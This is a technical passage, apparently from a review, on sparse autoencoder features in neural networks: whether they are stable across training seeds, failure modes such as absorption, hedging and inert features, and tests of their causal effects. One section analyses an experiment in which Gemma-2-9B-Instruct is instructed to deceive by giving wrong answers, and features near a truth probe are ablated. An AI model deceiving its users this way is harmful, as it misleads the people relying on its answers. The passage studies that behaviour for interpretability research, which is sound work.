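Substituting this back gives a minimum layer error of 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching codes, the error can't fall below 0.51. To get it down to 0.25, cρ must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Since ρ can't exceed 1, no match with a decoder cosine below about 0.87 can meet the limit.

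The layer error depends on which feature is the reference. If a match has the same direction and firing pattern as the reference but 60% of its strength, the error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Swapping the two raises r to 1.67 and the error to 0.44. A researcher checking a published claim should therefore use the feature in the claim as the reference.

### Predicting which ablations carry over

Li compared two ways of predicting the output test without running the later layers. The *cosine rule* predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds on the development setting. The *layer rule* predicts a pass if the layer error, measured on a separate set of images, is at most 0.25.

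| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 (2.2%) | 66 (2.6%) | 86 (3.4%) |
| Layer rule | 34 (1.3%) | 23 (0.9%) | 34 (1.3%) |

These error rates look especially low at layer 6 because most pairs there fail, so predicting failure every time would be wrong for only 12% of pairs. Of the 304 layer 6 pairs that passed the output test, the cosine rule rejected 53, or 17%. Most of its mistakes were wrong rejections like these, and across the three settings it accepted only 20 pairs that failed the test.

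SAE training seems to produce few pairs of features whose encoder and decoder vectors both match closely but whose effects differ. Directions are therefore more informative about effects than the shuffled encoders might suggest, provided that the researcher also compares encoder rows and sets a decoder threshold much higher than 0.7.

Li designed the layer rule after seeing the results of the output test, so he might have favoured a rule that happened to suit those pairs. He therefore sampled another 128 features from each SAE and scored them on new images with all thresholds fixed. The layer rule again made fewer errors, with 32 to 38 pairs wrong per setting compared with 58 to 63 for the cosine rule. It also did better when he measured only the single vector each encoder produces to summarise an image.

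Much of the layer rule's accuracy comes from comparing codes. On new images, a rule based on ρ alone made 41, 57 and 45 mistakes in the three settings, while a layer rule with a fitted threshold of 0.246 made 42, 27 and 28. A rule based on the ratio of code norms alone was almost useless, with 328 to 1,102 mistakes. No part of the formula matched the whole in every setting, though leaving out the decoder cosine gave slightly fewer mistakes than the full formula at layer 6.

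The layer rule is also much faster. At DINOv2 layer 6, it took 0.010 seconds per pair, plus one shared pass through the early layers, while the output test took 1.081 seconds per pair. A researcher could screen thousands of pairs with the layer rule and run the output test only for features that matter to a causal claim. Running the output test only where the two rules disagree would have required 37 to 68 tests per setting, but it would have missed 13 to 27 wrong predictions on which the rules agreed.

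### When the later layers magnify a small difference

Some of the layer rule's mistakes could come from the choice of images, because a layer or output error close to 0.25 can easily cross that limit on another sample. Li found eight pairs on which the two measures disagreed consistently across four sets of 250 images, and tested them on another 250. Only one disagreement was clear enough to pass a strict check for the effect of image sampling.

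That pair comes from the half-width SAEs for layer 11 of DINOv2. It clearly passed on layer error (0.178) but clearly failed on output error (0.451). Only one block and a final normalisation follow layer 11. The error had reached 0.408 before the normalisation, so most of the growth happened in that block.

The match's effect was only about 8% larger than the original's, both at the edited layer and at the output, so a difference in strength doesn't explain why their effects differ. Putting these numbers into the same error formula gives a cosine of about 0.92 between the two edits at layer 11 and about 0.79 between their effects on the output. The last block must have been unusually sensitive to the small difference between the edits.

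Later layers can also reduce a difference. For six of the eight pairs, the layer error was above 0.25 but the output error was below it. In one, an error of 0.327 at layer 6 shrank to 0.238 at the output. These mistakes are less serious because wrongly rejecting a match only wastes a usable feature, while wrongly accepting one can make an effect seem reproducible when it isn't.

### Firing agreement in language models

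Lim and colleagues found that matched features in language models usually fire together. For each stable feature in their Pythia-70M SAEs, they correlated its codes with those of its best match under another seed. The median correlation was 0.90 with both 64 and 128 active features per token. The median was at most 0.03 when the comparison was instead with the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, or a random feature of similar frequency.

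This is good evidence that most decoder matches between these SAEs are real counterparts, and that cases like the malware and medical features are uncommon. Agreement was highest in the most crowded parts of the dictionary, where false matches seemed most likely. The median correlation there was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the most isolated features.

A correlation of 0.90 still doesn't show that the ablations are interchangeable. For features that rarely fire, the correlation is close to the code cosine ρ, so we can use it in the layer-error formula to estimate roughly how similar the decoder directions must be. With ρ = 0.90, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.96 to bring the error down to 0.25, and a decoder cosine of 0.90 gives an error of at least 0.34. The average best-match cosine in these SAEs was 0.79 across all features, including the unstable ones, so many matches probably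 fall short of 0.96.

Lim and colleagues also kept the data order fixed and ran no ablations. They note that firing on the same inputs does not establish that two features have the same causal role. Their results are compatible with Li's, since most of Li's pairs with high cosine similarity also passed his output test. Running that test on language models would show how often an ablation carries over in those models.

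### Inert features

Features with matching directions can still fire differently. This also matters within a single SAE, when a researcher uses decoder cosine to decide which feature represents a known concept. Bal tested this on the 22 properties of the toy network described earlier, counting a property as recovered if its best match had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Bal measured three things for each property and its best match.

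The *fired fraction* is how often the matched feature has a non-zero code on inputs that contain the property. Bal used 500 inputs in which only that property was present. If the fired fraction is zero, the feature is inert, and ablating it can't have any effect on those inputs.

*Ablation specificity* compares the intended effect of removing the feature with its side effects:

ablation specificity = drop in the property's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

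If ablation lowers the property's output by 0.5 and changes the other properties' outputs by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means ablation affected the property about as much as it affected the others. *Steering specificity* is the same ratio when the researcher instead steers with the feature on inputs that lack the property and measures the rise in the property's output.

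These are the results from the deterministic rerun mentioned earlier:

| TopK SAE | Recovered, of 22 | Inert | Median ablation specificity | Median steering specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 | 2 (9%) | 134 | 38 |
| k = 13 | 18 | 3 (17%) | 68 | 17 |

(The medians also include a few recovered matches to properties that the network mostly dropped.)

Bal's much higher headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of 22 best matches in the k = 13 SAE never fired. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as features that passed the cosine test, but they include matches below 0.90. For matches that did pass, the rerun's 3 of 18 is the better estimate.

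Even that count differs slightly between two builds of the same software. One feature, with a cosine of 0.924, is so close to the TopK cut-off that rounding differences determine whether it fires. On Windows, 4 of the 19 features were inert.

Decoder cosine still partly predicted causal effects. Among the features that fired, its correlation with the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 for k = 4 and 0.47 for k = 13. The difference suggests that cosine may be least reliable in a poor SAE, but each correlation comes from only about 20 features in one training run.

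### Opposite-direction pairs

All five inert matches in the table have the same cause. A network can store two properties along one line by giving them opposite directions, p and −p, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network did. An SAE feature with decoder direction p fires for the property at p but not for the one at −p, because its codes are never negative. But its absolute cosine with both directions is 1, so an unsigned matching rule would count it as representing both properties.

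In the k = 4 SAE, feature 78 matched the directions of both property 1 and property 8. It fired on every input that contained property 1, and its ablation specificity for that property was 535. Its absolute cosine with property 8 was 0.9997, but it never fired on inputs that contained property 8, so ablating it on those inputs had no effect.

Unlike ablation, steering had a strong effect. When Bal steered feature 78 with a negative strength, the edit pushed the activation along −p and raised the output for property 8, with a specificity of 310. The five inert matches had steering specificities between 143 and 310, far above the median in either SAE. Steering alone would therefore suggest that feature 78 controls property 8, even though ablating the feature has no effect and monitoring its code would never detect the property.

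Using signed cosines prevents this mistake, because a match at −0.9997 then fails the threshold. The same fix applies to cross-seed comparisons that use absolute cosines, such as the one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Checking the layer error would also rule out an opposite match, because that error can't fall below 1 when c is negative.

Bal argues that these cases arise because the SAE learns only one feature for each pair of opposite properties, and that better training can't fix them. The SAE's low reconstruction error makes this explanation doubtful. Each property is present in 5% of inputs, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its average squared strength when present is one third. If its direction has a length of about one, failing to reconstruct it would add about 0.05 / 3, or 0.017, to the loss. Missing two properties would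 add about 0.033, but the k = 4 SAEs in Bal's original runs had a total loss of only about 0.011. If the rerun had a similar loss, other features must have been reconstructing the two properties. Bal matches each property only to the feature whose direction has the highest absolute cosine with it, and may therefore have picked inert features and overlooked others that do fire for the properties.

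*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method for generating text descriptions from a feature's direction, and reports that reversing a direction in a language model need not give the opposite concept. For example, the method described one feature as "lessons learned" and its reversal as "lesson plan". Researchers therefore can't assume that steering backwards along a feature produces the opposite concept, or that two features with nearly opposite directions form a meaningful pair.

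### How far the toy result carries

Bal is the study's only author. The rates of 9% and 17% come from one run per SAE on a toy network and are not estimates for real models.

Bal also ran a very small test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 hand-written concepts, he used eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not, and estimated its direction as the difference between the average activations on the two sets. Only 7 concepts had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to an absolute cosine of 0.5, and 1 of the 7 matches never fired. With so few matches, the 95% interval for the inert share is 0.4% to 58%.

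The estimated directions are also questionable. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether this feature has many meanings or the result comes from how he estimated the directions. An inert match in this test could therefore mean that the direction was wrong rather than that the SAE feature failed to fire for a concept it represents. Absorption, in which more specific features fire in place of a general one, could also explain why a feature does not fire.

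The fired fraction is useful even if inert features turn out to be rare. It takes only one encoder pass on prompts that contain the concept. A value of zero explains a null ablation result that a researcher might otherwise take as evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

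## Errors that every training run repeats

Retraining an SAE from a new seed exposes only the errors that depend on the seed. If an error comes from the training objective or the training data, every run is likely to repeat it, and the affected feature will look stable. Low reconstruction error and agreement between runs guarantee the right dictionary only under strict conditions.

### When two runs must agree

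The uniqueness theorem described earlier, which Song and colleagues adapt from Hillar and Sommer, guarantees that two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scaling of their directions, if both reconstruct a sufficiently varied data set perfectly with at most k active features per input. Each dictionary must also meet the *spark condition*, which requires that two different codes with at most k active features never produce the same activation.

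The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, and the spark condition requires it to be greater than 2k. Otherwise some combination of 2k or fewer directions adds up to zero. Moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for one activation. In m dimensions any m + 1 directions are dependent, so k can be at most m/2. Bal's toy SAEs roughly fit this limit. In eight dimensions it allows k = 4, which recovered every property, but not the larger values of k, which recovered fewer. (The fit is only rough because a dictionary with two opposite directions fails the condition at any k.)

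The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, which can be far more than an SAE needs. For 16 features with k = 3, there are 560 ways to choose the active features, so the theorem's formula, k·C(n, k)², gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 activations. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in their test with 16 features, about 5% of that number, and TopK still recovered the features almost perfectly.

To argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards the spark condition, they use a round-trip property: decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result must return the same code. This implies the spark condition, because an encoder can't return two different codes for one activation. However, an SAE with more features than dimensions can't have this property exactly if k is at least 2. Suppose that features i and j have codes s and t. Apart from a constant, the encoder's reading for feature j is

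s(eⱼ·dᵢ) + t(eⱼ·dⱼ)

where eⱼ is the encoder row of feature j. This must equal t for all positive s and t, so eⱼ·dᵢ has to be zero for every other feature i, and eⱼ·dⱼ has to be 1. No decoder direction could then be a combination of the others, which is impossible when directions outnumber dimensions. A dictionary can still meet the spark condition without the round trip, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

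Even when all its premises hold, the theorem identifies only the dictionary that generated the activations, not how the model uses it. For example, an early layer might encode a word's spelling along a direction that no later layer reads. Every run could recover that direction, even though ablating it would not change the model's output.

### Agreement between seeds as a proxy for truth

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, Song and colleagues propose agreement between seeds as a substitute for recovery. In their 16-feature test, agreement and recovery rose together during training and ended at similar values. Agreement here is the PW-MCC described earlier, and recovery is the same average computed between an SAE and the true features. The two measures separated when the dictionary had the wrong size:

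| True features | SAE features | Recovery | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the oversized SAE's lower agreement to *selection ambiguity*, in which several learned directions match one true feature about equally well. The recovery average also covers only the 80 learned features matched to true features, while the agreement average covers all 160. If those 80 averaged 0.95 agreement and the other 80 averaged 0.59, the overall average would be 0.77.

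The undersized SAE's recovery score makes it look more accurate than it is. In a follow-up with the same dictionary sizes and 20-dimensional activations, the SAEs scored about 0.74, but even a random direction in that space has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of the 800 true features. When Song and colleagues sorted the true features into 100 groups whose members fired together, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 but recovery stayed the same, so agreement can improve without the features becoming more accurate.

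SAEs also learn more features for common concepts than for rare ones, and retraining with a new seed doesn't change this. When some groups of true features were more common than others, the number of SAE features that matched a group grew roughly with the 1.4th power of its frequency, so a group ten times rarer would get about one twenty-fifth as many features.

Agreement can be higher than recovery when every run makes the same error. If the true direction is (1, 0) and every run learns (0.8, 0.6), agreement is 1 and recovery is 0.8. Song and colleagues described agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery because it was lower in these tests, but the bound doesn't hold in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* makes a similar point about evaluation metrics, which can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

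### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on most US cities but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own features. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

Let (1, 0) represent "US city" and (0, 1) represent "New York". An ordinary US city has the activation (1, 0), and New York has (1, 1). Two SAEs can reconstruct both perfectly:

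| | "New York" decoder direction | Features active on New York | Sum of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

A sparsity penalty favours the absorbed version whether it counts active features or adds up their codes. The "US city" feature keeps its correct decoder direction, but its encoder row becomes (1, −1), so the feature has a value of 1 on other US cities and 0 on New York.

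Ablating "US city" on prompts about New York then has no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the general concept there. Ablating "New York" removes both concepts, so the researcher would attribute the general concept's effects to the specific one. Because the "US city" feature fires correctly on most cities, checking how often it fires would reveal the problem only if the researcher checked New York separately.

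Both checks can miss absorption. The reconstruction error is zero in this example, and the training objective favors absorption under every seed. Even if two runs absorbed different cities, their "US city" decoder directions would still match, because absorption changes that feature's encoder but not its decoder. Comparing the two runs' codes on the same prompts would reveal the difference.

The stability of absorbed features across training runs is inferred from how training works. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption rates for Matryoshka SAEs with ten seeds per setting, but did not report whether the same absorbed features reappeared across seeds. The reliability of these rates is also uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* left the absorption metric out of its audit because the metric diagnoses one specific failure instead of overall quality.

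A low cosine between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction, such as the 0.71 in the example, can be a warning sign of absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) measured this cosine for the main features of 50 families of related words in Pythia-160M and found an average of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.59. High values don't rule out absorption. If the "New York" part of the activation were three times as strong as the "US city" part, an encoder row of (1, −0.33) would be enough to switch the general feature off, and the cosine would be 0.95. *HiPACE* also tested a proxy based on which feature fires most strongly. The preregistered criterion was a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, and the proxy failed again in a replication.

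### Hedging

Hedging happens when an SAE is too narrow to give two correlated concepts a feature each. Squared error then rewards a single feature that mixes them. Chanin and colleagues studied the simplest case, an SAE with one feature and two perpendicular concepts of strength 1, where the second concept occurs only with the first. Ignoring biases, the direction with the lowest error is as follows:

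| First concept alone | Both concepts | Cosine with first | Cosine with second | Error of this direction | Error of the first concept's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of inputs | 10% | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10% of inputs | 30% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Here, a better reconstruction score comes with a less accurate feature. Mixing also distorts ablation. In the second row, an input that contains only the first concept has the activation (1, 0), and the feature contributes (0.58, 0.49) to its reconstruction. Removing that contribution leaves (0.42, −0.49), so the edit also pushes the activation away from the second concept, which the input didn't contain.

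If the two concepts occur together less often than chance, the feature includes a negative amount of the second. Chanin and colleagues found no mixing in the feature when the concepts were independent, although the decoder's bias still contained some of the second concept.

One test for hedging in real SAEs adds 64 features to a trained SAE, continues training it, and also continues training the original on the same text. If an old feature had partly represented a concept that lacked its own feature, its decoder direction should move when the concept gets one. The hedging score is the amount of this movement that lies in the space spanned by the new features, minus the amount expected for random directions. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even those with 65,536 features showed some. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than SAEs trained with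 an L1 penalty.

In one case, a single feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features came to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link stylesheets. Ablating the "rel" feature before this change would probably have removed some of the stylesheet concept too.

Nobody seems to have matched hedged features across seeds. Chanin and colleagues found only one minimum in the loss for the one-feature case, which suggests that every run should learn the same mixture. A larger SAE can combine its concepts in more ways, so its runs may differ. But Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries shared more of their features across seeds, so a researcher who chooses a narrower SAE to pass the stability check may get more hedging.

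Widening the SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small inner dictionaries reconstruct the activation on their own, but these dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect one weighting to remove both problems for every feature.

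*HiPACE* uses the word "hedge" for a different measurement, one minus the absolute cosine between a feature's encoder row and decoder direction. Hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it changes the encoder row and decoder direction in the same way, so this score would be about zero for the mixed features in the table. The low scores in *HiPACE* therefore don't show that its features are free of mixed concepts.

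*SynthSAEBench* creates the conditions for both problems. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and SAEs trained on it usually have only 4,096 features. These conditions may be one reason no architecture tested on it recovers its features perfectly.

### A wrongly chosen L0

An SAE can also mix concepts when it has enough features but can't use enough of them at once. Suppose that six of ten inputs contain only a common concept, (1, 0), two contain only a rarer one, (0, 1), and two contain both, (1, 1). A TopK SAE has two features but k = 1. With the correct directions, it misses one concept on each of the last two inputs, for a total squared error of 2. It does better with

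d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.53, 0.85)

which lowers the total error to 0.76. The feature for the rarer concept now contains a good deal of the common one. A run could also settle on a worse solution, with a total error of 1.39, that mixes a little of the rarer concept into the common feature instead. The features of the two solutions would have cosines of 0.96 and 0.85 with their matches, so they would pass a stability threshold of 0.7 even though the runs made different mistakes.

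With k = 2, the correct dictionary can reconstruct everything, but so can others. For example, directions proportional to (1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 1) also give zero error with non-negative codes. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't distinguish these dictionaries, and the result may depend on the seed.

This fits the advice of Song and colleagues, who say low agreement with acceptable error may mean k is too high, while high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean it is too low. They call the second result consistent but incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that agreement falls at both extremes, and when they varied k on synthetic data, they reported recovery but not agreement. That experiment also had eight active features in eight dimensions, twice what the spark condition allows, so the theorem can't explain why recovery was best at the true value of k.

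Several language-model studies described earlier measured a loss of stability when k is high, but the claim that a low k produces stable errors is still an inference. Chanin and colleagues did find that BatchTopK SAEs hedged more at very low L0, but the effect was small compared with that of dictionary size. Chanin's paper *Sparse but Wrong* addresses the wider problem and claims in its subtitle that incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

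### Concepts that are not single directions

The uniqueness theorem assumes that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that instead lie along shapes called manifolds, which are often curved. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a circle, years form a helix, and temperatures form a line.

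Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, but an SAE can learn seven directions, one for each day, and reconstruct every day with a single active feature. Training for sparsity favors this solution, and every run could learn the same seven features. Each would be a good detector of its day, but none would show that the model arranges the days in a circle.

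Steering with these features can also produce unnatural activations. Adding the "Wednesday" direction to a Thursday activation gives a vector that points halfway between the two days but is 1.8 times as long as either. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly.

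In one study, researchers trained SAEs of five architectures on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that fired according to the decade. Ablating one of these features would test only part of how the model represents the year.

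Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why features differ between runs, because different sets of local features can cover the same shape equally well. This seems more likely for continuous concepts such as temperature than for discrete ones such as the days of the week. They compared SAEs with different architectures, sizes and sparsity levels, and found that decoder directions aligned weakly while codes aligned strongly on inputs from the same manifold. But they did not compare SAEs that differed only in their seed, so the explanation for differences between seeds is an inference.

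Their results also affect how researchers should group features for a joint ablation. In a small test with three features for each of three manifolds, cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to identify which features belonged together, and how often they fired together was a better guide. Grouping features by clustering their decoder directions could therefore leave out part of the concept.

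### The training data

Song and colleagues define consistency as agreement between runs on the same data, and the main published stability figures also come from runs that share a dataset. Song and colleagues argue that a recurring feature is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution, but that abstraction may reflect the choice of text as much as the model.

The merged feature from the earlier example, with direction (0.8, 0.6), can arise in this way. If refusals, along (1, 0), and medical language, along (0, 1), always occur together in the same proportion in the training text, every run can learn the merged feature, which then passes both gates. An SAE trained on texts where the two concepts occur separately would learn two features. The merged feature would have a cosine of 0.8 with the new "refusal" feature, so it would also pass a comparison across datasets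 at a threshold of 0.7.

Researchers can detect the merged feature by measuring reconstruction error on prompts that contain only one of the two concepts. For a refusal without medical language, with an activation of (4, 0), the merged feature leaves a normalised error of 0.36. For medical language without a refusal, the error is 0.64. Such prompts are therefore a useful test even when the SAE's average error is very low.

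There is less evidence on datasets than on seeds. Informal experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that changing the training dataset alters more features than changing the seed, even though the SAEs reconstruct activations on text from other datasets reasonably well.

### Models with random weights

A feature can also come from the text or the model's architecture rather than from anything the model learned. In earlier tests on models with random weights, Heap and colleagues (2025) compared reconstruction and interpretability scores using Pythia, while Gerasimov and colleagues found much lower cross-seed stability than in the trained model. But a feature that passes the stability check may still not reflect learning, because all seeds share the same text and architecture.

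To check a single feature, such as one labeled "refusal", a researcher can train another SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and compare when the two SAEs' features fire on the same text. Decoder cosine doesn't work for this comparison because the two models don't share a coordinate system. If a feature from the random model fires on the same tokens as the "refusal" feature, the firing pattern alone is not evidence that the trained model has learned a concept of refusal.

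## Testing a feature's effect and deciding what it supports

To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the result, because low reconstruction error and a close match in another SAE do not show an effect. Running the easiest tests first saves work, because they often make the harder ones unnecessary.

### Six tests in order of cost

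The first test is to run the encoder on prompts that contain the concept and count how often the feature fires. If it never fires, there is no point in ablating it on those prompts. Zero firings on 500 prompts means, with 95% confidence, that the feature fires on less than 0.6% of such prompts. The same count on similar prompts without the concept shows whether the feature is selective. For example, a "refusal" feature that fires on 95% of refusals and 90% of other replies is a poor detector of refusals.

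The next test is to ablate the feature while keeping the reconstruction error in place, which takes one extra run of the later layers per prompt. If the behaviour changes, the feature doesn't merely accompany it, and the change can't be due to losing the reconstruction error. The test doesn't show whether ablating any other feature of similar size would have had the same effect.

Steering tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour, which matters when other features can compensate for an ablated one. The steering has to have the right sign. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, even when a feature pointed opposite to the property it matched. In one test case the effect was exactly zero, because the toy network's output layer replaces negative values with zero. It also helps to steer at several strengths, because an effect that appears only at the greatest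 strength may come from pushing the activation far outside its normal range.

Comparing the tested feature with control features shows whether its effect is unusual. The controls should fire about as often as the tested feature on the same prompts, and their edits should be about as large. Decoder directions have length one, so the size of an ablation on a token is the feature's code, and matching the root-mean-square code is enough to match the size of the edits. If the tested feature is no different from 20 matched controls, the chance that its effect is the largest is 1 in 21, or about 5%. This holds only if the researcher picked the feature without looking at its effect on those prompts.

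Repeating the ablation with the feature's match from another seed rules out effects that depend on how one SAE happened to divide the activation. This check comes late because it usually requires training another SAE. The researcher can use the layer error to screen out poor matches before running the later layers.

Finally, the output has to stay coherent, because a model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing. For a multiple-choice task, counting valid answers may be enough. For free text, someone has to grade the replies, and the researcher should also measure how much the edit raises prediction loss on unrelated text.

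### Features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues applied several of these tests in the truth-probe experiment described earlier, in which Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of a released SAE once by the alignment between each feature's decoder direction and the probe, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's code.

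The rankings had little in common. Their top 100 features overlapped by only 12, although chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Ablated features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
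| Random | 0.8% |

The mask selects the features that contribute most to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly they fire as well as their direction. Only 3 of its 16 features were also among the 16 most aligned with the probe. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the mask's features did. Every answer was still "True" or "False", and ablating the features high in both rankings moved the output distribution by an average of only 0.11 nats.

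The random control is weak because it matches the tested set only in number of features. If 100 of the 16,384 features fire on a token, a random set of 16 will contain an active one only about 9% of the time, so most control ablations probably removed nothing. The features most aligned with the probe are a better comparison. Ablating them removed more of the activation than ablating the set high in both rankings, but changed fewer answers.

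The direction of the changes also has to be compared with how often the model originally gave each answer. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as a mark of causal features. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller contrast than 86 to 4.

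Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The prompt was an instruction to deceive by giving wrong answers, so the ablation increased the model's compliance. A researcher who had labelled these features "deception" would have expected compliance to fall.

The measured effect also depends on how many features are ablated. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features high in both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The lowest-ranked features shifted the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the effect. Testing only the full set of 126 would have shown a much weaker effect.

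When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, the probe-aligned ones 8.5% and random ones 1.0%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the first two sets was smaller. The paper also reports results over five seeds, which change the sample of statements but not the SAE. The experiment supports an edit claim about features of this SAE. It can't show whether another SAE would contain features with the same effects, and Tiwari and colleagues say it does not establish a general mechanism for deception.

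### Features that predict wrong answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features that predict a model's mistakes also help cause them. It uses Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice datasets. The main outcome is the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

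A feature can predict mistakes for uninteresting reasons, such as firing whenever the correct answer is labelled A. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore measured how much each feature's activity depended on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. They excluded any feature that ranked above the 80th percentile on any of these measures. These exclusions and further requirements cut 81,304 candidates to 2,205. They then ranked features by predictive strength and checked which ones pointed towards a right or wrong answer, which left 55.

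They edited each feature on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They made five edits to the feature's code on each prompt: setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were active on the test prompts.

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
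| Average change in margin, question and option tokens | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected, question and option tokens | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Average change in margin, final prompt token | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The changes in margin are absolute values. The percentages count each of the five edits separately, which makes the selected features appear to correct errors on question and option tokens three times as often as the random ones. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 combinations of feature and prompt, while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 combinations. If each combination is counted once, the selected features corrected roughly 0.4% of the cases the model had originally got wrong, and the random features roughly 0.3%. The selected features also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones, about as many as they corrected.

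The difference in margin is also fragile. The random features were not exactly matched for frequency or edit size. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the selected features still had a larger effect on option tokens, but the results for question tokens and for both together were compatible with no difference.

Random features had a larger effect than the selected features at the final prompt token, possibly because the screening removed features tied to particular answer letters, which may matter most just before the model answers. If so, the screening made the selected features easier to interpret but also less influential at this position.

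Stronger steering did not reliably produce a larger change. On question and option tokens, increasing the strength fourfold raised the average change in margin from 0.164 to 0.268, a factor of only 1.6. The change grew with each increase in strength for 51.8% of feature-prompt combinations, compared with 46.6% for random features. The direction of the effect was also no more consistent across prompt templates and answer orders than for random features. These features can shift the model's preferences slightly, but the results don't support the claim that they represent a cause of wrong answers.

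A large effect on the output can come from a feature that is active on most prompts and has little to do with the concept. In a second comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that selects features for detecting false statements. At the final token, the selected features changed the margin by an average of 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features did. But they fired on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the random features, and 95.5% of them failed the artefact screen. They did not correct detectably more errors than the random features.

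### Decoder geometry and a failed pre-registered check

It would save a lot of computation if decoder directions alone showed which features matter. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, looked for such a sign and did not find one. They scored features by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an edit from a gradient instead of running the edit:

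scoreᵢ = E | fᵢ · ∂L/∂fᵢ |

Here fᵢ is the feature's code and L measures how far the output distribution changes. For an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B, the top 2%, or 328 features, were called causally active. The decoder directions of these features and of controls matched for magnitude differed very little in length or in average cosine with the other decoder directions.

This null result covers only those two statistics. If the matching used decoder length, the matching itself made the lengths equal. An average over thousands of cosines can also hide alignment with one important direction. Delisle and Tan's tiles, for example, stand out only by their alignment with the dominant component.

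The score is only a proxy for the effect of ablating a feature. Its rank correlation with the effects of exact activation patching, which swaps in values from another input, was 0.84. The correlation was only 0.36 for setting features to zero and 0.19 for setting them to their mean, and the latter is compatible with zero. The 328 features are therefore not necessarily those whose ablation would have the largest effect. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the number of features above the threshold to 3,040, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

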